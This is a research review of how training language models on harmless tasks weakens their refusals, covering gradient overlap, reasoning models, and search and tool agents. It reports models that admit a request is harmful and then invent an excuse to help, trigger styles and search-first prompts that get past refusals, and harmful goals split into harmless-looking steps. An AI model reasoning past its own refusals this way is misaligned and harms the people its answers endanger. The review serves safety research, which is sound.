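Within maths, sharpening spreads from questions a model has solved to questions it has not. In *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, Song, Kempe and Munos (2025) counted the different final answers to each training question, both in a training run and in the same number of samples from the starting model. On questions the model had not yet solved, the training run produced fewer distinct answers. Every attempt at those questions was wrong, so the reward gave no gradient on them, and the team attributes the narrowing to updates on the questions the model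 did solve.

Jin and colleagues found that entropy also fell on prompts from outside maths, though less than on maths prompts. They measured the model's uncertainty about the words of the prompts, not the variety of its responses. They also found that GRPO raised the probability the model gave to its maths answers, both correct and incorrect.

None of this shows that a model becomes more consistent in how it responds to harmful requests. A narrower range of answers to an unsolved maths problem may come from habits specific to maths, such as always trying the same method first. Refusals may also depend on parts of the network that training on maths hardly changes.

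The maths-only runs by Khattar and colleagues come closest to a test of sharpening, and attack success changed little in them. But these were rates over whole prompt sets, and sharpening would also leave them unchanged if as many borderline prompts settled into refusals as into answers. The averages that Cho and colleagues published have the same limitation. To detect sharpening, researchers would need to sample each harmful prompt many times before and after training and compare its refusal rates.

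## How training on harmless tasks changes answers to harmful requests

When all the training prompts are harmless, any loss of refusals on harmful requests must come from transfer, where an update on one prompt changes the model's replies to others because the same weights produce all of them.

### The overlap between two gradients

Suppose the model trains on a single rollout $y$ to prompt $x$, with learning rate $\eta$ and advantage $A$. A plain policy-gradient step moves the weights by $\eta A\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$. If the step is small, the log-probability of a response $y'$ to another prompt $x'$ changes by approximately

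$$\Delta\log\pi_\theta(y'\mid x')\approx\eta\,A(x,y)\;\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y'\mid x')\cdot\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$$

The dot product at the end is the overlap of the two gradients. If it is positive, making $y$ more probable also makes $y'$ more probable. If it is negative, $y'$ becomes less probable, and if it is zero, the probability of $y'$ stays about the same.

*Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) uses a more detailed version of this formula to study how training on one example affects a model's responses to other prompts. It separates how the loss on the training example pushes the model's outputs, how strongly the shared weights link the training prompt to a second prompt, and how the resulting change affects the probabilities on the second prompt. The simple version assumes plain gradient steps, but Adam rescales the step for each weight,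 so the real overlap will differ somewhat.

Suppose a model either refuses or answers each prompt $x$, and its log-odds of refusing are $\theta\cdot\phi(x)$, where $\theta$ is the model's parameters and $\phi(x)$ is a feature vector of length 1. The model refuses a security exercise $x$ 30 percent of the time and a harmful request $x'$ 95 percent of the time, and $\phi(x)\cdot\phi(x')=0.8$. The gradient of the log-probability of answering the exercise is $-0.30\,\phi(x)$, and the gradient of the log-probability of refusing the harmful request is $0.05\,\phi(x')$. Their dot product is $-0.30\times0.05\times0.8=-0.012$. With a learning rate of 0.1 and an advantage of +1, one update on a successful answer to the exercise lowers the log-probability of refusing the harmful request by about 0.0012, which reduces the refusal rate from 95 to about 94.9 percent.

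Small changes like this add up. Suppose training continues until the model refuses the exercise only 3 percent of the time. The table shows how often the model would then refuse two harmful requests, depending on how similar their features are to those of the exercise.

| Feature similarity | Request refused 95% of the time | Request refused 99.9% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 99.9% |
| 0.1 | 93.6% | 99.87% |
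| 0.5 | 83.6% | 99.6% |
| 0.8 | 70% | 99.2% |

The same shift in log-odds that removes a quarter of the refusals for one request can barely change the refusal rate for a request the model almost always refuses. A test set made up of such firmly refused requests could therefore miss much of the effect of training on harmless tasks.

The example keeps the features fixed, whereas a real model's features change during training. *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation* (2025) found that the links between prompts changed in size as language models were fine-tuned, but that their direction changed very little. If this is also true of reinforcement learning, the overlap at the start of a run should be a reasonable guide to what happens later.

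### What makes the overlap large

Training on harmless prompts could most obviously affect answers to harmful ones when the two share wording. "How do I kill a Python process?" is harmless but looks a bit like a request for help with violence. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, measured how strongly the weights linked harmful prompts, harmless prompts that look harmful, and ordinary instructions, using 25 of each. The link between harmful and harmful-looking prompts was particularly strong and stayed strong throughout safety training.

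The opposite problem also occurs, where SFT on refusals of harmful prompts makes a model refuse harmless ones. In one study, refusal rates on the two kinds of prompt rose together, and by the end of training the models refused more than 20 percent of the harmless prompts that looked harmful. Even on an ordinary question about hurricanes, the probability of refusing reached about 10 percent for part of the training. Safety training caused less over-refusal when the models had first been trained to represent the two kinds of prompt differently, which is fairly good evidence that similar representations were part of the cause.

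*Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025) proves that the influence of one example on another is symmetric to first order. So if learning to refuse harmful prompts makes a model refuse harmless lookalikes, learning to answer the lookalikes should make it refuse fewer harmful prompts. However, Lu and colleagues measured only the size of the influence, not whether it was positive or negative.

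Responses can also overlap because they open in the same way. A model that has started to apologize will very likely go on to refuse, and one that has started working on the task will very likely go on to answer. SFT often teaches an opening the model would rarely choose. If the model gives the first token of the target text a probability of 1 percent, the gradient on that token's logit is 0.99, compared with 0.01 if the probability is 99 percent. The new opening may then replace the apology in responses to harmful requests too.

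Finally, harmless and harmful prompts may share an internal feature that controls whether the model complies or refuses, even when their wording has little in common, as with a maths problem and a request for a weapon. Ordinary maths training with GRPO hardly changes whether the model complies or refuses, for two reasons. The model almost never refuses a maths problem, so the gradient from answering one does almost nothing to discourage refusals. The advantages in a group also sum to zero, so if all eight rollouts answer, the incorrect ones cancel whatever effect the correct ones have on refusals. The same cancellation applies to any opening words that all eight share.

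The cancellation isn't exact in the original GRPO objective, which divides each rollout's update by its length. If correct solutions tend to be shorter, the net update slightly raises the probability of the shared opening. In SFT, every example has a weight of 1, so nothing cancels. This could partly explain why SFT on harmless data has often damaged refusals while RLVR on maths has not.

### Learning to answer prompts the model used to refuse

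Wang and colleagues studied how training a model to answer harmless prompts it initially refuses affects its answers to harmful requests. In their first experiment, they inserted words associated with danger into ordinary instructions and used SFT to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to give the ordinary answers. They varied the number and position of these words. In each cell below, the first figure is the share of training prompts that the model refused before training, and the second is the share of 520 harmful requests from AdvBench that it did not refuse afterwards.

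| Position of the words | One word | Two words | Four words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the prompt | 100%, 13% | 81%, 9% | 100%, 17% |
| End of the prompt | 72%, 9% | 64%, 6% | 94%, 5% |
| Scattered | 33%, 11% | 43%, 32% | 91%, 69% |

Adding four words to the training prompts initially caused almost the same number of refusals whether the words came at the end or were scattered throughout. After training, the model failed to refuse 5 percent of harmful requests when the words had been at the end and 69 percent when they had been scattered. Wang and colleagues conclude that training on harmless tasks reduces refusals of harmful requests only under two conditions. The model must refuse many of the training prompts at first, and there must be no shortcut that lets it answer them without becoming less inclined to refuse in general. When the words always come at the end, the model can learn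 to ignore them there. Each setup had only one training run, so small differences between setups mean little.

The team then rewrote 1,000 whole instructions to make refusals more likely, which left no fixed cue for the model to ignore. The same Llama model refused 34.2 percent of these prompts before training and 1.9 percent afterwards. On AdvBench, the share of harmful requests it did not refuse rose from 1 to 94 percent. The average harmfulness of its responses rose from 1.01 to 2.82 on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 1.13 after training on the original instructions and 4.64 after SFT on harmful answers. Many of the new non-refusals must therefore have given only limited harmful help.

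The most convincing experiment used four sets of prompts with the same 100 target answers. The model became more harmful after training on sets it had initially refused more often. Its initial refusal rates were 6, 18, 49 and 88 percent, and its harmfulness scores after training were 1.07, 1.62, 1.72 and 2.03. Only the wording of the prompts differed, so the content of the answers can't explain the trend.

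The effect of mixing in other data is less clear. In the smaller Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the attack success rate was 15 percent when half of the 1,000 training examples used rewritten prompts, and 94 percent when all of them did. But with 1,000 rewritten examples and 2,000 GSM8K problems, it was 56 percent, even though only a third of the prompts were rewritten. The number of different prompts the model learns to stop refusing may matter more than their share of the mixture.

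The team tried to show that the direction of the change was responsible by training the model to refuse the rewritten prompts instead. This didn't work, because the model then refused between two-thirds and all of a set of ordinary instructions, which made its perfect safety score on AdvBench uninformative. Comparing weight changes gave only weak support. In the matrices the team examined, the changes from training on the rewritten prompts had a cosine similarity of 0.14 to those from one kind of harmful training, compared with 0.11 for the original prompts.

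### What carries over to reinforcement learning

SFT supplies an answer even when the model would never have given one itself, so its push against refusing equals the refusal probability $p$, whereas the push from an outcome reward is $p(1-p)q$. If the model refuses a prompt 99.9 percent of the time and 60 percent of its other responses succeed, the push is 0.999 under SFT and about 0.0006 under the outcome reward. On the prompts that Llama always refused when a word came at the start, an outcome reward would have no answers to reinforce.

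In reinforcement learning, then, the condition that matters is the number of borderline prompts in the training set. Wang and colleagues' four matched sets don't settle this, because their refusal rates measure the share of prompts refused, not how often the model would refuse each one.

Reinforcement learning can also weaken refusals more directly. Wang and colleagues never trained a model to make the text of a refusal less likely, but reinforcement learning does this whenever a refusal receives a negative advantage. Since refusals tend to use the same few words, this update could also lower the probability of many of the words used to refuse harmful requests.

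The shortcut condition probably also applies here. If all the refused prompts in a coding set are security exercises with the same introduction, the model can learn to answer whenever it sees that introduction. No such rule will cover refused prompts that span many subjects and styles. The lack of a shortcut may be why attack success rose when Khattar and colleagues added harmless instruction prompts to majority-vote training, though they didn't measure how many of those prompts the models had been refusing.

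### Reasoning that leads past a refusal

Reasoning models write out their thoughts before they answer, so a habit learned on maths has more chances to affect the reply to a harmful request. In *Self-Jailbreaking*, Yong and Bach (2026) tested nine open reasoning models on the 313 harmful prompts in StrongREJECT. They report attack success rates below 5 percent before reasoning training and between 60 and 95 percent after it.

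In many of the harmful responses, the model's reasoning first identified the request as harmful and then made up a reason to help. When asked how to steal customers' card details, one model wrote that the user might be a security professional testing a shop's defences, although nothing in the prompt indicated this. Others treated the request as fiction or a hypothetical question. Yong and Bach call this self-jailbreaking. It accounted for roughly 20 to 60 percent of the successful attacks, and in more than 85 percent of these cases, the reasoning correctly described the request as harmful or illegal.

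The models had very different training, which matters a great deal here.

| Reasoning training | Models |
|---|---|
| SFT only | s1.1 (three sizes), two R1-distilled models |
| Reinforcement learning only, according to the paper | UniReason 14B, Nemotron 1.5B |
| Both | Phi-4-mini-reasoning |

The ninth model, rStar-Coder, was trained on code-reasoning data. Most of the evidence, including the most detailed analysis, comes from supervised fine-tuning (SFT). In that analysis, Yong and Bach measured s1.1-7B's internal activations along a direction associated with complying. On harmful prompts, the starting model's score was strongly negative, while s1.1's was strongly positive in the later layers. Strengthening a separate signal for perceived harm, just after the sentence that excused the request, made the responses safer again.

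Two models are listed as using only reinforcement learning. Nemotron is a poor test of its effect because Nvidia built it from an R1-distilled model that had already gone through SFT on long reasoning, and its behaviour may come from that earlier stage. UniReason was trained on 47,000 maths problems and is a cleaner test if its starting checkpoint had learned to refuse. In that case, an attack success rate of at least 60 percent would be a serious counterexample to the other maths runs, where results barely changed.

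The tests are also hard to compare. Yong and Bach fixed the reasoning at 500 tokens and counted attacks as successful using a fairly low threshold of 2 on a harmfulness scale from 1 to 5. Their attack success rate for s1.1-32B was at least 60 percent, while the model's harmful rate in Cho and colleagues' results was about 44 percent on their own prompts. Some of the gap therefore comes from how the two groups measured harm.

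Yong and Bach searched the s1.1 training data for frequent phrases such as "maybe the user" and found none of them, so the model hadn't simply copied the wording of its excuses for harmful requests. Maths training may instead have taught it a more general habit of getting past obstacles. Making a convenient assumption and carrying on is often a good way to solve a maths problem, and a reward for correct answers would reinforce it. This explanation is a guess, but it would apply to either training method.

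Adding only 50 examples of reasoning about safety to the SFT data for s1.1-7B raised refusal rates above 95 percent and preserved the model's reasoning ability. It is unclear whether a similar number would be enough in a long reinforcement learning run, because the reward would continue to change the model after it had learned from those examples.

### More compliance while the model still recognises harm

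A model could also lose refusals by becoming more compliant in general, without any special reasoning. *DataShield* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) looked for this in Llama-3-8B-Instruct after SFT on harmless instructions. It extracted one direction in the model's activations that separated harmful from harmless prompts, and another that separated compliant responses from refusals. The two directions were nearly orthogonal in the middle layers, which suggests that recognising harm and deciding to comply are largely separate processes.

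After training on harmless tasks, activations on harmful prompts had moved far in the compliant direction but only slightly toward the harmless side. Harmful and harmless prompts remained clearly separated in plots of the activations. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model could still detect harm but had become more likely to comply. Kabir and Tiganj found a similar result with reinforcement learning, though they explicitly rewarded compliance with harmful requests.

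The compliance direction came from comparing harmful answers with refusals, so it may represent harmful content as well as compliance. The plots show that information about harm is still present in the model, but they don't show whether the model still uses it when choosing a response.

Zhang and colleagues provide stronger evidence by selecting the training data. Before training, they scored each harmless example by how far it would shift the model's activations in the compliant direction. Training on the high-scoring examples substantially reduced safety, while training on the low-scoring ones largely preserved it. This is close to a test of the overlap formula, but the scores use a shift in activations instead of the overlap between gradients.

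The risky examples were more often open-ended questions with long answers. If the same applies to outcome rewards, training on chat tasks should be more dangerous than training on maths problems. The RL-Zero versions of Olmo 3 fit this pattern, as the chat model gave far more unsafe answers than the maths model. However, they started from a base model that had few refusals to lose.

For GRPO to raise compliance in general, the advantages must not cancel. A judge that scores helpfulness could keep them from cancelling by giving higher scores to fuller and more direct answers, even if no rollout refuses. A program that checks a number rewards an eager tone only when that tone happens to correlate with correct answers.

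### How far rewarded compliance spreads

The studies of self-jailbreaking and compliance mostly used SFT. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) tested how compliance spreads in reinforcement learning. They trained gpt-oss-20b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, with GRPO, rewarding answers to harmful requests restyled as maths problems and penalising answers to the same requests in plain wording. The training also included borderline requests and ordinary chat.

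After 60 training steps, the model gave seriously harmful answers to 82 percent of new restyled requests, up from 8 percent, while the rate on plain requests stayed low. The rate rose somewhat for requests restyled as programming tasks and barely rose for those presented as a scene in a story or introduced with "hypothetically". Compliance seems to have spread furthest to the style most like the one in training, as expected if the spread depends on gradient overlap.

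The reward explicitly penalised harmful answers to plain requests, so the low rate on them is weaker evidence than it seems that harmful answers stay limited to requests in the maths style. A second experiment used an unrelated opening paragraph as the cue instead. The starting model gave no harmful answers with or without it. By the end of training, the model answered 96 percent of harmful requests with the cue and under 1 percent without it. But midway through, it also gave harmful answers to as many as a third of the requests without the cue.

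At first, the model therefore complied with many harmful requests even without the cue, and it later learned to comply only when the cue was present. Ordinary training on maths or code doesn't penalise harmful answers to requests without the cue, so nothing would undo this early compliance. The model responded to the cue's meaning as well as its wording. A paraphrase that shared none of the cue's key words also produced harmful answers, while versions that denied its central claim did so less often.

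Khursheed and colleagues also trained models on a written constitution of rules before applying the same reward. These models initially gave harmful answers to at most 1.4 percent of restyled requests. They learned the rewarded behaviour more slowly than gpt-oss-20b, reaching 60 percent after 60 steps, but had almost caught up by 120 steps. In 92 percent of their harmful answers, the models first reasoned that the rules did not apply, compared with 34 percent for gpt-oss-20b. Reinforcement learning can therefore produce the kind of reasoning that Yong and Bach describe, at least when the reward favours harmful answers.

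In the control experiment that comes closest to harmless training, the team replaced the restyled harmful requests with borderline and ordinary ones, and rewarded the model for answering them or, in some runs, for following its constitution. After 60 steps, the rate of harmful answers to restyled requests had risen only to about gpt-oss-20b's starting rate of 8 percent. The rate for plain requests stayed low.

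The control included only models with constitution training, so it doesn't show what would have happened to gpt-oss-20b. It also kept plain harmful requests in the training mixture and still rewarded the model for not answering them. That should have protected refusals, so the control probably underestimates how much compliance would spread from harmless prompts alone. Still, after 60 steps, models with constitution training reached about 60 percent compliance when the reward favoured harmful answers, compared with about 8 percent in the control. Rewarding harmful compliance directly seems to have a far larger effect than rewarding answers to borderline requests, at least over that many steps.

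### When transfer should be weak or strong

Training on harmless tasks should affect answers to harmful requests least when the model already answers every training prompt and a program checks only the result. There are then no refusals to penalise, and the gradient updates to the responses' shared opening mostly cancel within each group. Ordinary maths problems and most coding exercises meet these conditions, so RLVR on them should change refusals only slightly, even without a KL penalty.

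The erosion of refusals should be much stronger when the training set contains many borderline prompts on different subjects and only answers earn reward. A mix of security exercises, questions about toxic substances and violent fiction would be riskier than any one of them in a standard format, because the model would be less likely to learn a narrow exception. A judge that rewards fuller answers adds to the risk, as does long reasoning if the model learns to make whatever assumption lets it finish the task.

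Training on harmless tasks should change the model's answers to harmful requests it refuses only 95 percent of the time well before its answers to those it almost always refuses. Answers to requests that resemble the training tasks should also change before answers to those that don't. Adding plainly worded harmful requests to the training and rewarding refusals of them should limit these changes, but mostly for requests with similar wording. In experiments by Khursheed and colleagues, this reward kept the model refusing plainly worded requests, but the model learned to answer the same requests when they were written in another style.

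## Refusals in models trained to call tools

A chat model's refusal is usually its whole reply. A model that can call tools takes a series of actions, such as searches, clicks or commands, and can refuse before the first action, partway through or only at the end. Training that rewards finished tasks can therefore change when the model refuses as well as whether it does. The timing matters because the model usually can't take back an email or a payment it has already sent.

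### Where a refusal falls in a sequence of actions

Suppose a model refuses 90 percent of harmful requests immediately. For the other 10 percent, it makes one tool call and then refuses 80 percent of the time, so it refuses 98 percent of requests overall. Now suppose training teaches the model to begin every task with a tool call but doesn't change what it does afterwards. It then makes a tool call on every harmful request and refuses 80 percent of them. Counting only refusals would show a moderate decline, from 98 to 80 percent, but miss the tenfold increase in tool calls on harmful requests.

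Current agents often start a task before they refuse it. *It Lied to a Doctor to Buy Poison Ingredients* (2026) tested agents that operate phones and found that they refused much more often over a whole task than at its first step. Four of the models, including AutoGLM-Phone, never refused. *SEAM* (2026) studied agents that use a computer through its screens. Even when the user had stated the harm, no agent refused on the instruction alone. The agents opened the relevant item and form, and stopped once the page confirmed what the user had told them.

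Agents sometimes take a harmful action even after seeing evidence of the harm. In one *SEAM* experiment with a DeepSeek model, the agent had to pass through the page that revealed the harm before deciding. It loaded that page in every run, yet 39 to 87 percent of runs ended in the harmful action, depending on where on the page the harm was revealed.

Sometimes no single step looks harmful enough to refuse. *AgentHazard* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2026) splits harmful goals into steps that each look legitimate. The coding agent Claude Code, running on the Qwen3-Coder model, carried out 73.63 percent of these attacks. These studies tested finished agents, so they don't show how much of the problem came from reinforcement learning.

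### What tools change without further training

Giving a model tools can make it refuse fewer harmful requests, even if its weights stay the same. In *Tool Specifications Matter*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refused 58 percent of harmful requests as a chatbot and 3 percent of the same requests as an agent with tools.

The team traced most of this to how the prompt formatted the tool descriptions. Agent software normally lists tools in a structured format, with nested fields for each tool's name and inputs. Using a refusal direction taken from ordinary chats, the team measured how well the model's internal activations separated harmful requests from harmless ones, where 1 is perfect separation and 0.5 is chance. The score was 0.927 in chat and 0.740 with the structured tool list. Rewriting the list as plain text raised the score to 0.885, while replacing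 its words with nonsense but keeping the structure raised it only to 0.776. Padding a chat prompt to the same length had little effect.

Pan and colleagues suggest that training on tool use teaches a model to treat the structured format as a cue to act. That is plausible, but they didn't compare models before and after the training.

*MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (Takehi, Hachiuma et al., 2026) found a smaller effect in 11 models that handle both images and text. Giving the models tools such as zooming and text recognition raised every model's rate of failing to refuse on each of three benchmarks, by an average of 5.7 percentage points. What the tools returned seemed to matter little, because the failure rate was 34.2 percent with a fake zoom tool that returned the original image and 34.0 percent with a real one.

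Failures also rose with the number of tool calls. Takehi and colleagues suggest that tool outputs bury the original request as they accumulate, and found that repeating the request before the final answer reduced failures. But a model that is going to refuse doesn't need to keep calling tools, so the number of calls may partly be a result of whether the model helps.

A study of how outcome-rewarded training affects refusals has to give the model the same tools before and after training. Comparing a chatbot without tools to a trained agent with them would mix the effect of the tools with the effect of the reward.

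### Training on search questions alone

Yang and colleagues trained instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and a Llama-3.2 model with 3 billion. They used two sets of factual questions, HotpotQA and Natural Questions, with no harmful requests. They trained each model with each combination of algorithm (PPO or GRPO) and search tool (a local copy of Wikipedia or live web search), and ran each of the 16 configurations once, with one random seed. Consistent results across the 16 runs are reassuring, but all the runs used the same questions and reward, so we can't tell from them whether a different reward would have had the same effect.

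The reward covered more than the correctness of the answer.

| Final answer | Followed the required format, including a search | Did not follow the format |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Incorrect, search found the right answer | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Incorrect, search did not find it | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| None given | – | 0 |

A small bonus for searching can have a large effect in GRPO. Suppose all five rollouts for a question are correct, but only three include a search. Those three get a reward of 1.0 and the other two get 0.8. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the advantages are about +0.82 and −1.22, the same as if the two rollouts without a search had been wrong. Training would push the model to search, even on questions it could already answer, until every rollout in a group searches.

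The trained models still refused harmful requests when the researchers simply asked them. On a refusal scale from 0 to 100, the 7B Qwen model scored 92.5 with local search, compared with 91.8 for its starting model. Llama scored 97.1, compared with 96.2 for its starting model. With web search, Qwen scored 91.1, below the starting model's 95.8. Like the starting models, the trained models often declined and then offered something harmless. For example, a model asked how to launder money might search for the legal consequences instead.

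The models' search queries were much less safe than their replies. The 14B Qwen model scored 94.5 for refusal and 92.5 for the safety of its answers, but only 22.8 for the safety of its queries. The query score is an average over queries, so we can't use it to work out how many requests led to a harmful search. Yang and colleagues report that Llama with web search produced harmful queries in 57.1 percent of cases. Someone who checked only the final replies would have judged these models safe.

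### When a search comes before the refusal

The team then made the models search before they could refuse, using either a short instruction from the user or a pre-written opening to the model's response. The table shows the effect with local search. The "search first" rows for trained models are averages over four versions of this trigger.

| Model and condition | Refusal | Answer safety | Query safety |
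|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B, trained, no trigger | 92.5 | 89.5 | 72.3 |
| Qwen 7B, trained, search first | 74.9 | 70.5 | 29.9 |
| Qwen 7B, starting model, search first | 75.3 | 74.8 | 37.0 |
| Llama 3B, trained, no trigger | 97.1 | 96.2 | 41.3 |
| Llama 3B, trained, search first | 80.4 | 78.3 | 16.7 |
| Llama 3B, starting model, search first | 79.2 | 78.1 | 22.5 |

Yang and colleagues report that query safety fell by up to 69.6 percent relative to the starting models. But their published scores give that figure only if one compares the same trained model with and without the trigger. With web search, the trained Llama model's query safety was 37.5 without the trigger and 11.4 with it, which is 69.6 percent lower.

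The trigger also did a lot of damage to the starting models. Their scores in the table come from a separate set of results, perhaps with a different mix of triggers, but a rough comparison suggests that training lowered query safety by about 6 or 7 points and barely changed refusal. Another measurement of the starting models gives a gap of about 11 points for Llama. The team trained these models with PPO and found a larger gap after GRPO. In the abstract of the conference version, Yang and colleagues report larger maximum drops, including 82.4 percent for query safety, and say the damage appeared within 50 training steps.

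The trained models also kept searching for longer. The starting models more often switched to a harmless search, whereas the trained ones refined a harmful query until they found an answer, then drew on the retrieved text in their reply. When Llama was forced to search ten times in a row, its queries became more harmless after the first few, but the early results still lowered its answer safety to 59.0 with local search.

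One version of the trigger put a search immediately after a refusal. The trained Qwen model's refusal score was 92.5, the same as without any trigger, but its answer safety fell from 89.5 to 70.9 and its query safety from 72.3 to 46.0. The model stated a refusal but then searched for the harmful information and used it. Any test that checks for a refusal near the start of the response would count these responses as successful refusals.

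The refusal scores may even be too high. When Yang and colleagues checked their judge model against human raters, they noticed that it often misclassified a decision to search again as a refusal.

### Why correct answers might favour harmful queries

According to the team, the reward favours queries that closely follow the user's question, because such queries tend to retrieve the right answer. This works well for factual questions, but it produces harmful searches when the request is harmful. The average similarity between Qwen's queries and the original requests rose from 0.62 without the trigger to 0.86 with it, on a scale where 1 means the closest match.

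Training on trivia questions affects refusals through transfer rather than direct pressure, because models almost never refuse such questions. The reward strengthens the tendency to search for whatever the user asked, which competes with refusing when the request is harmful. The text of the refusal can survive because training hardly affected it.

Yang and colleagues think GRPO did more damage than PPO because it gives all tokens the same advantage, which reinforces a copied query as strongly as the correct answer it leads to. However, the two setups also differed in other ways, including that the GRPO runs allowed four rounds of search and the PPO runs only two.

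Another experiment produced the opposite ranking. In *SafeSearch*, Zhan, Budiman-Chan and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on factual questions, with a reward for correct answers and a small penalty for bad formatting. They tested the model on three sets of harmful prompts without forcing it to search.

| Model | Harmful rate on RRB (%) | StrongREJECT (%) | WildTeaming (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
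| No search tool | 16.2 | 14.3 | 81.7 |
| Search tool, no further training | 29.1 | 27.3 | 83.9 |
| Search tool, PPO | 32.4 | 36.3 | 87.3 |
| Search tool, GRPO | 23.0 | 20.0 | 78.8 |

PPO made the search agent more harmful and GRPO made it less harmful, although both reached similar accuracy on the factual questions. Giving equal credit to every token therefore can't be enough to make GRPO worse. Zhan and colleagues added a term to GRPO that limits how far the probability of selected tokens falls, which may have preserved some of the model's earlier behaviour. The safe replies also became less helpful after GRPO, so the model may simply have given shorter or blunter refusals.

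Adding the search tool before PPO training raised the harmful rate on RRB and StrongREJECT by 13 points, more than the training itself did. PPO raised the harmful rate more in a 3B model, from 52.7 to 63.5 percent on StrongREJECT.

On RRB and StrongREJECT, harmful replies were most common when the agent had issued an unsafe query and least common when it hadn't searched. After PPO training, the 7B agent searched on 62.5 to 72.8 percent of harmful prompts, depending on the set. But blocking its unsafe queries lowered the rate of harmful replies only from 32.4 to 30.5 percent on RRB and from 36.3 to 31.1 percent on StrongREJECT. Removing unsafe documents lowered it even less. The agent could still produce most of the harmful replies without those documents, so retrieved text explains only a small part of them.

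### A direction for harmful searches

Yang and colleagues also looked for a sign of the change inside the models. They recorded the hidden state, the network's internal activations, at the marker that opens a search. For Qwen, they computed a direction by averaging these states over harmful requests with the trigger and subtracting the average for the same requests without it, where the model had refused and then made a harmless search. The starting Llama model rarely searched after refusing, so for Llama they compared harmful with harmless requests, using the trigger on both.

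Over 200 steps of GRPO, the models became more accurate on factual questions, but their queries under the trigger became less safe. By the end, their hidden states lay about 2.5 times as far along the harmful-search direction as those of the starting models.

The team tested whether the direction affects behaviour by adding it to the starting models' hidden states during generation. The number of safe queries rose from 78 to 158 out of 267 for Qwen, and from 57 to 132 for Llama. This is good evidence that the direction influences queries, but the paper defines the direction as pointing toward harmful searches, so adding it should have made the queries less safe. A reversed sign in the steering experiment would explain the mismatch.

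Qwen's direction was nearly orthogonal to the refusal direction that Arditi and colleagues' method finds, so a model could move a long way along one while barely moving along the other. This is consistent with refusals staying intact while queries got worse. Adding the refusal direction produced even more safe queries, 178 of 267, but it did so by making the model write refusals into the search box. The separation may not be general, because in Qwen the kind of direction that the team used for Llama had a cosine similarity of 0.55 with the refusal direction at one layer.

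### A penalty on the harmful-search direction

The team then used the direction to change the reward. During training on harmless questions, it subtracted a penalty whenever a search began from a hidden state on the harmful side:

$$r=r_{\text{task}}-\lambda\max\big(0,\;\hat h\cdot\hat d\big)$$

Here $\hat h$ is the normalised hidden state at the marker that opens the search, $\hat d$ is the harmful-search direction, and $\lambda$ was 16. A frozen copy of the starting model computes the hidden state, so the trained model can avoid the penalty only by writing different text, not by changing how it represents the same text.

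The penalty can work without harmful training data because some harmless searches (9.7 percent for Qwen and 13.6 percent for Llama) also fall slightly on the harmful side. Their average projection was about 0.04, so the penalty at $\lambda=16$ was about 0.64, nearly two-thirds of the reward for a correct answer. In Qwen's run, the penalty applied to about 65 percent of queries in the first 25 steps and under 1 percent by step 50.

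The software cuts off each response at the search marker before computing the hidden state, so the penalty can depend only on the question and the reasoning before the search, not on the words of the query. GRPO then applies the lower reward to the whole rollout, including the query.

After 200 steps with the penalty, query safety under the trigger was 39.7 for Qwen and 24.8 for Llama, slightly above the starting models' 37.0 and 22.5. Accuracy on factual questions hardly changed. Refusal scores fell from 75.3 to 74.0 for Qwen and from 79.2 to 74.8 for Llama. The penalty brought the models back to their starting level of query safety, as the team intended, but with scores of about 40 and 25 out of 100, many of their queries were still harmful.

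As a control, the team repeated the training with a random direction, saw no benefit, and concluded that the choice of direction matters. But all 30,016 training queries fell on the negative side of the random direction, so the penalty was always zero and the control was the same as training without a penalty. A better control would use an unrelated direction that penalises about as many queries as the original. Without that control, some of the benefit may have come from penalising searches at all, regardless of direction.

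Adding 8,000 harmful requests to the training data gave similar results to training on harmless questions alone. Training only on harmful requests, with the penalty but no reward for answers, failed because the model stopped searching or issued a meaningless placeholder query.

Yang and colleagues tested the repaired models with the same kind of trigger they had used to find the problem, not with attacks designed to get around the penalty. They also used only one-sentence requests and search tools. It is unclear whether training on code execution, where a single command can do damage, has the same effect.

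### Rewarding safe actions directly

Zhan and colleagues took a more direct approach and mixed about 12,200 harmful prompts into the factual questions. On a harmful prompt, an unsafe final answer scored −1.5 and a safe one scored from 1 to 4, depending on how helpful it was. They also gave each safe query a small bonus and each unsafe query a larger penalty, assigned at the end of the query itself. Because PPO computes advantages for each token, the model can learn which action was the mistake.

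The 7B agent's harmful rates fell to 2.2, 0.2 and 1.9 percent on the three sets, with no loss of accuracy on factual questions. Without the rewards for individual queries, the rates were 8.9, 5.8 and 3.6 percent, so most of the improvement came from scoring the final answer for safety and the rest from scoring the queries. The 3B agent improved less, and its harmful rate on WildTeaming was still 48.9 percent. The training prompts came from the same source as WildTeaming's test prompts, so the other two sets better indicate how far the training generalised.

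### Refusal as an action

A developer can also give the agent a specific action for refusing. In *Learning When to Act or Refuse*, Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues (2026) trained agents to plan, optionally write a safety check, and then either call a tool, answer or refuse. Refusing is also a tool call, which ends the task and records a reason. The model can refuse at any step, and the software can detect exactly when it does.

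The reward has to account for when the model refuses. Suppose one of four rollouts refuses immediately, one takes a harmful step and then stops, and two finish the harmful task. A reward that checks only whether the task ended in a refusal gives the first two the same advantage, +1. Agarwal and colleagues instead had a judge model compare each pair of complete rollouts, with one point for a win and half a point for a tie. If the judge prefers earlier refusals and treats the two harmful rollouts as equal, the scores are 3, 2, 0.5 and 0.5. The advantages are then about +1.41, +0.47, −0.94 and −0.94, so training reinforces the immediate refusal most. Their full reward also included points for correct formatting and a penalty for length.

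After GRPO training with this reward, Qwen2.5-7B refused 87 percent of harmful agent tasks, up from 74 percent, while its refusals of harmless tasks rose only from 13 to 15 percent. When a single score for each rollout replaced the pairwise comparisons, the model refused 79 percent of harmful tasks. When the explicit safety check was removed, it refused 59 percent, even though the refusal tool was still available.

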